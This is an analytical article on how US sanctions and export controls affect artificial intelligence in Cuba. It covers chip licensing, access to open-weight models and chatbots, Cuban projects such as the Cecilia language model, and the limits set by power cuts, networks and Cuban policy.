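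The government named eight entities and two people the same day, including two Chinese and two Cuban technology businesses. Castillo (2026), in *U.S. Targets Chinese Firms for Supplying Military Gear to Cuban Army*, identifies the Chinese businesses as China National Electronic Import and Export Company (CEIEC), a state-owned exporter of defence electronics, and Beijing H&C Technologies. Washington accuses both of supplying Cuba's armed forces through Duna, a Cuban company it had sanctioned in August. OFAC's *Cyber-related and Transnational Criminal Organizations Designations; Cuba Designations; Publication of Cuba-related Determination* (2026) describes Beijing H&C as a state-owned wholesaler of electronic and telecommunications equipment. The Cuban businesses are Cubaelectrónica, which imports supplies for the electronics industry, and Tecnosime, which provides commercial and technical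 services. The other targets were connected with oil shipping or the Cuban elite.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Cuba's rulers were "hoarding the island's energy, shipping, and technology resources for its own enrichment", according to WDBO's *US escalates economic campaign against Cuba and targets China-based suppliers* (2026), an Associated Press report. Washington also has a security argument. In July the State Department reported that China operates three of 18 known signals intelligence sites in Cuba. CEIEC had been under US sanctions since 2020 for helping Venezuela's government restrict the internet and monitor dissidents. Concern about surveillance equipment is reasonable, given what Cuban officials have said about their own use of facial recognition.

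However, the determination reaches much further than that concern, covering suppliers of classroom computers as well as suppliers of army radios. The State Department has said that humanitarian trade may continue, but it mentions only food, medicine and medical devices, not computers. Writing from an anti-war position, DeCamp (2026) argues in *US Imposes New Sanctions on Cuba, Ramping Up Collective Punishment* that the measure could drive foreign companies out of major sectors of Cuba's economy. This seems likely for any company that values its access to American banks more than its Cuban sales.

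Havana called the August sanctions part of a "hostile policy of harassment", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Sanctions Entities, Individuals Helping Communist Cuba's Military* (2026). A week before the US announced the November sanctions, the UN General Assembly condemned the embargo for the 34th year, although after US lobbying several countries voted against the resolution or sat out the vote for the first time. Beijing promised "all necessary measures" in response to the November sanctions, according to The Rio Times' *China Warns US Over Cuba Sanctions on Firms* (2026).

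### A server for a Cuban university

Suppose a state university in Cuba wants to buy a server with eight advanced AI chips for teaching and research.

An American seller would need a license from BIS. The exception for consumer devices excludes state schools, and the exception for Support for the Cuban People doesn't cover chips under such strict controls. A server for training models is hard to present as telecommunications equipment, so the seller would have to rely on the case-by-case policy for education. BIS would also have to consider the separate restrictions on advanced chips for D:5 countries. It could refuse on either ground, and very probably would. If BIS did approve the sale, the seller would normally need no further permission, because an OFAC general license covers exports from the United States that BIS has authorised.

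A seller in a third country would need the same BIS license for a server with American-designed chips, even if a factory in Taiwan had made the chips and another company had assembled the server. If the seller were a foreign subsidiary of an American company and the server were not entirely of US origin, it would also need a specific license from OFAC, which other statutes may prevent OFAC from granting. An independent foreign seller would also have to consider the November determination, in which OFAC did not specify whether a single sale counts as operating in Cuba's technology sector.

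US export controls can apply to Chinese-designed chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including specific models of Huawei's Ascend, risked violating those controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that the warning concerned General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in an item when they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS reasons that designing or producing such chips probably involved US technology for which someone needed a license.

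China does not accept that US law should govern a sale between a Chinese company and a Cuban university, and BIS cannot easily enforce its rules against either of them. If a chip really contained no American parts and was designed and made without American technology, the EAR would not apply to it. The November determination could still apply to the seller, because it depends on what the seller does in Cuba, not on how the chip was made. This is the largest change of 2026 for Cuban AI, because suppliers must now consider whether Washington might punish them for doing business in Cuba, as well as whether US law covers their products.

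### An open-weight model and a US chatbot

The university would have far less legal trouble obtaining a model to run on a machine it already owned. The EAR generally exclude software and technology that developers have published for anyone to obtain, and freely downloadable weights normally qualify. Even the Diffusion Rule's control on weights did not cover open models. The exclusion covers only the published files. An American firm that wanted to adapt the model for the university or provide paid support would be dealing with Cuba and would need OFAC authorisation.

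A chatbot is a service because its weights stay on the company's computers. BIS has long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server does not receive an export, as long as they cannot download the software or obtain its code. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces part of this position to a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, and says the November rule narrows the position without overturning it. The new rule targets computing on a far larger scale than a student in Havana asking a chatbot a question.

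The legal question about chatbots therefore falls mainly to OFAC. Its Cuba regulations, which the Treasury amended in September 2026, restrict services to Cuba but authorise some internet services. In August 2021, after the Cuban government cut back internet access during protests, OFAC and BIS published a fact sheet on what companies could already provide, to help Cubans "seek, receive, and impart information". That purpose fits private citizens much better than ministries or state universities, and an authorisation for citizens would not necessarily cover those institutions.

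Companies add restrictions of their own. In 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed Cuba among the countries where people could use its services. OFAC's authorisations permit a service but do not oblige anyone to offer it. A company may leave Cuba out because its lawyers believe the law requires it, or because the market is too small to justify the cost of checking users and the risk of a penalty. Díaz-Canel's complaint that the blockade closes websites and apps to Cubans therefore covers both legal prohibitions and commercial decisions. The law itself prohibits advanced chips, but the message a Cuban user sees when a chatbot is unavailable does not show whether the US government or the company made the decision.

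## What Cuba has to build AI with: people, computers, networks and electricity

Cuba cannot legally obtain advanced American chips, and the main American chatbots are not offered there, so anyone building AI in the country has to start with what it already has. Its main asset is its university researchers, some of whom also advise the government or work for software companies.

### The universities and their graduates

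The University of Informatics Sciences (UCI) in Havana dates from 2002 and has always combined teaching with software production. Havana's science and technology park, the first of its kind in Cuba, is on the UCI campus and adopted that model. The park is open to private firms, and OnCubaNews reported that it supported more than 50 projects in its first three years.

UCI also has a role in policy. In October 2025 it held a "day of artificial intelligence" at its scientific convention in Varadero, where Communications Minister Mayra Arevich presided over the official launch of the national AI consortium, according to MINCOM. The consortium appeared at the Havana trade fair a month later. Its 22 founders include UCI, the University of Havana, ETECSA and private companies, and are meant to coordinate projects to avoid duplicating work, as CiberCuba's *Cuba's Artificial Intelligence Consortium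 is born* (2025) explains.

UCI and a military hospital are developing an AI system to help doctors diagnose thyroid nodules. Garcia mentions no accuracy figures or patient numbers, so its medical value is unknown. *The Birth of HPC Cuba* (Cruz and Roefs, 2017) describes an older project, in which researchers at a Cuban neuroscience centre trained a neural network to recognise states of deep sedation using nine measurements from a single brain-wave channel. Cruz and Roefs report that the network was correct 95% of the time, but they don't say how many patients supplied the data.

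The University of Camagüey leads much of Cuba's AI cooperation with China. An international AI research institute opened there in October 2023, OnCubaNews reported, after a university in Hebei had worked on the idea since 2019 with universities in Camagüey, Villa Clara, Cienfuegos and Havana. In January 2025 the institute's president, Yailé Caballero of Camagüey, still described it to Díaz-Canel as a project, and presented it mainly as a way to train people. Caballero also took part in talks with C-DAC, an Indian computing centre, about joint research and AI certificates for Cuban students, according to Prensa Latina (2025).

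Cuba has trouble keeping the people it trains. Official statistics show that the population fell from about 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to about 9.7 million three years later, mostly through emigration. They do not show how many AI specialists left, but programmers can find work abroad more easily than most. According to MINCOM, Alejandro Rosete, a professor at the Technological University of Havana, argued at a conference in October 2025 that people can make a career in AI in Cuba only if they can earn what their work is worth. The government has partly accepted this argument. Its June 2026 reforms promise more competitive pay to boost exports of digital services.

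### Cecilia, PlataformIA and SocIA

The best-documented Cuban AI system is Cecilia, a language model that the University of Havana released in May 2025. It has 2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. According to MINCOM, Yudivián Almeida, one of Cecilia's creators, told a conference that building a large language model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while smaller ones are limited but affordable.

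The University of Havana's *Cecilia* describes how the team built its model by taking Salamandra 2B, an open-weight Spanish model, and continuing its training on Cuban text. The text came from ten years of newspapers, the Cuban online encyclopedia EcuRed, the country's laws, more than 400 literary works and hundreds of song lyrics. It totaled about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the team trained the model on it twice. Almeida said the team had collected 207 GB of data. A billion tokens of plain text take up only about 5 GB, so most of the data was probably formatting, duplicates or text that the team could not use.

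The University of Alicante in Spain collaborated on the model, and a Spanish language-technology project paid part of the cost. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center had trained the original Salamandra on 256 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, according to the center's *ALIA 40b*. The University of Havana's description does not state where or on which machines the Cuban part of the training ran, but the job was small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. Two passes over a billion tokens would therefore need about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which one modern AI chip could finish in about a day.

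Cecilia is a foreign model with additional Cuban training, but it gives Cuban engineers a real degree of technological sovereignty because they hold their own copy. The university's description includes no test scores, so it does not show that Cecilia handles Cuban Spanish better than Salamandra does.

Much less is public about PlataformIA, which students at the Technological University of Havana created and the software company Avangenio presented. Users in Cuba can chat, write text and generate images with it, and programmers can connect their own software to it. Avangenio later introduced SocIA, a set of AI agents that work with text, audio and video. According to CiberCuba's *An artificial intelligence agent developed in Cuba has been presented*, the company's head of AI strategy, Alain Abel Garófalo, said users preferred it to foreign products in comparative tests. The article gives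 no details of the tests.

OnCubaNews's report on PlataformIA and CiberCuba's report on SocIA don't identify the underlying models. Both products probably wrap foreign models, because training models for text, images and audio from scratch would cost far more than a small Cuban company could pay. The president of the state business group that includes Avangenio called SocIA a "sovereign platform". The accuracy of that description depends on whether SocIA runs open-weight models on Cuban servers or relies on a foreign company's servers.

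### Old clusters and scarce chips

The most detailed public list of Cuba's research computers is nearly ten years old. In a February 2017 presentation, Cruz and Roefs described plans to give every Cuban scientist access to clusters, which are linked computers that work on one problem together. UCI and the Central University of Las Villas were each to have 74 machines with 12 GB of memory apiece, and the University of Oriente was to have a 512-core cluster. Las Villas also planned a system with two Nvidia K80 cards, which were launched in 2014. These are the only AI-capable chips on the list. Cruz and Roefs also listed frequent power cuts, poor connections and the embargo as obstacles.

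More recent evidence suggests that researchers still lack good chips. In *Feasibility of hybrid computing on premises to foster the AI strategy*, Pérez Pelaez, Puig Contreras and Cruz Enriquez (2025) compared training image-recognition models at Las Villas on graphics chips and on ordinary processors. They studied this because institutions sometimes cannot afford graphics cards or fast networks, and they noted that renting cloud computing requires regular payments and may put private data at risk. They concluded that spreading the work over ordinary processors is feasible. This method suits small image models, but ordinary processors would be far too slow to train a large language model.

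Power cuts limit the use of even the computers that universities have. *Computing experience from Cuba* (Gutiérrez Menéndez, 2023) describes an eight-machine cluster at InSTEC, a technology institute of the University of Havana. In a power cut, its battery lasts only long enough to save work in progress and shut down properly.

### Networks and ETECSA's data centres

Cuba's international internet traffic long depended on ALBA-1, an undersea cable from Venezuela that entered service in 2013. ETECSA and the French company Orange built a second cable, Arimao, which arrived from Martinique in 2023. In November 2022 a committee of US agencies led by the Justice Department recommended that regulators refuse permission to extend the ARCOS-1 cable to Cuba, which would give the island a direct link to the United States. The committee argued that ETECSA would control the landing station and that Cuban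 intelligence could gain access to Americans' data.

Cuba has a smaller share of households with an internet connection than any other Latin American country except Haiti, according to CiberCuba. Mobile service also fails during power cuts. In December 2025 a blackout shut down more than half the mobile base stations in Havana and Pinar del Río, while Santiago de Cuba, where infrastructure had collapsed, had barely 3% coverage. An office could therefore keep an AI system running on batteries while its intended users were unable to reach it.

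The government wants outside money to improve this infrastructure. In June 2026 Prime Minister Manuel Marrero told the National Assembly that foreign investors could help expand ETECSA's data centres. Private Cuban firms would be allowed to offer cloud computing, internet telephony and call centres, although the state would keep restrictions on infrastructure it considers critical to national security. CiberCuba called the plan an acknowledgement that the state cannot sustain this infrastructure alone.

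Private cloud services may matter more for AI than new investors. A small business or a university department could rent a few hours on a private provider's server instead of importing its own. The provider might also find it easier to get fuel for a generator, because in February 2026 the United States began allowing companies to resell Venezuelan oil to Cuba's private sector. But it would still depend on ETECSA's network and on imported servers. Foreign investors now also risk sanctions, because putting money into a Cuban data centre could count as operating in the technology sector, which the United States made subject to sanctions in November.

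### Running a 40-billion-parameter model through a blackout

In some parts of Cuba in 2026, power cuts have lasted 20 to 22 hours a day. An office with 20 hours of cuts would have four hours of grid power a day to run ALIA 40b, an open-weight Spanish model with 40 billion parameters.

Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights alone would take up 80 GB of memory. Rounding them to 4 bits loses some quality but shrinks them to 20 GB, which fits on a single 32 GB graphics card. Downloading the file over a phone connection would still be difficult, because 20 GB is more than three times the data ETECSA sells a customer in pesos. A university with its own connection could download the file once and share copies on a disk.

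A computer with one such card might draw 500 watts while working. The table compares it with a server with eight advanced AI chips, which draws about 10 kilowatts. The solar figures use an estimate by InSTEC engineers that 5 kilowatts of panels, covering about 20 square metres, would produce around 22 kilowatt-hours a day in Cuba.

| | One-card computer | Eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for 24 hours | 12 kWh | 240 kWh |
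| Battery for a 20-hour cut | 10 kWh | 200 kWh |
| Solar panels to cover daily use | 2.7 kW (11 m²) | 55 kW (220 m²) |

These are minimum figures, because batteries lose some energy and panels produce less on cloudy days. If the office charges its battery from the grid, the battery must take in 10 kilowatt-hours during the four hours when there is power. With the computer running too, the office would draw about 3 kilowatts. This is manageable for one building, and the InSTEC engineers had about 25 square metres available for panels. The eight-chip server would need 60 kilowatts during the same four hours, or a roof of solar panels the size of a tennis court, not counting the power for cooling.

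Cecilia needs far less. Its weights take up about 4 GB at 16 bits and a little over 1 GB at 4 bits, so it can run on an ordinary laptop.

### Does the embargo explain the lag?

The Cuban government's case is strongest on advanced chips, which US export controls put almost out of reach, and on fuel. In 2026 the United States stopped oil tankers, which worsened the blackouts that shut down servers and phone masts. Cuba closed schools and universities during the fuel shortage. Less visibly, the embargo also reduces Cuba's export earnings and makes foreign banks wary, which leaves less money even for equipment that other countries are willing to sell.

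Cuban specialists also blame their government's policies. Alejandro Piad Morffis, another of Cecilia's creators, told the October 2025 conference that taxes on creating AI products reach 70%, which he called a tax on innovation. He said it was cheaper to write traditional software, or to import products and resell them. Alina Ruiz warned at the same event that Cuban technology organisations rarely work together. CiberCuba cites experts who say that an overcentralised economy has stifled competition and investment. The state can also be criticised for spending more on hotels and related property than on the power grid for years.

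The government can justify some of these choices. It has reason to want control of its networks because the United States openly seeks regime change, and it built hotels to earn the foreign currency that the embargo makes scarce. But national security does not require a 70% tax on products that the president wants more of, or explain why the state waited until 2026 to let private firms sell ordinary cloud services.

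Open-weight models help to separate the effects of US restrictions from other causes, because US law generally lets Cubans download them. The University of Havana built Cecilia from one despite the embargo. Many useful systems need less computing power than these models. Annette Morales González-Quevedo of Datys, a Cuban company that works on facial recognition, told the conference that small specialised models are still more effective than large language models for many Cuban tasks, and that it makes no sense to use 7 gigabytes where 50 megabytes will do. Chip controls cannot explain why Cuba has so few products based on small models.

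Building on a foreign model is not a sign of embargo damage either. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model released in February 2026, is based on Llama 3.1 from the American company Meta, according to Convergencia Latina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026). Latam-GPT has 70 billion parameters, 35 times as many as Cecilia, and Amazon's cloud company had a role in the project. The embargo probably explains part of the size difference, because Cuban universities cannot easily use American cloud services.

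Lack of money is a separate constraint from US export law. ETECSA has bought network equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers for years, so export law did not stop it from building a mobile network. Before 2026, shortages of masts or basic servers were therefore due more to Cuba's lack of foreign currency than to any ban on buying them. The embargo contributed to that lack, as did weak exports and an inefficient state economy. This reasoning is less reliable after the November sanctions, which may keep Chinese suppliers away too.

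The US and Cuban governments share the blame for Cuba's telecommunications problems. US policy is generally to approve equipment that improves Cubans' communications, yet US agencies opposed the cable that would have linked the two countries directly. They objected mainly because ETECSA, a Cuban state company, would control the landing station. Cuba had left no independent operator to run the station instead, although the agencies' fear of Cuban espionage might have blocked the cable even if there had been one.

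The embargo is the main reason Cuba lacks advanced chips, and US pressure is a major reason its blackouts became so severe in 2026. They explain much less of the shortage of small, practical AI products, and the Cuban government could cut the tax on those products without US permission.
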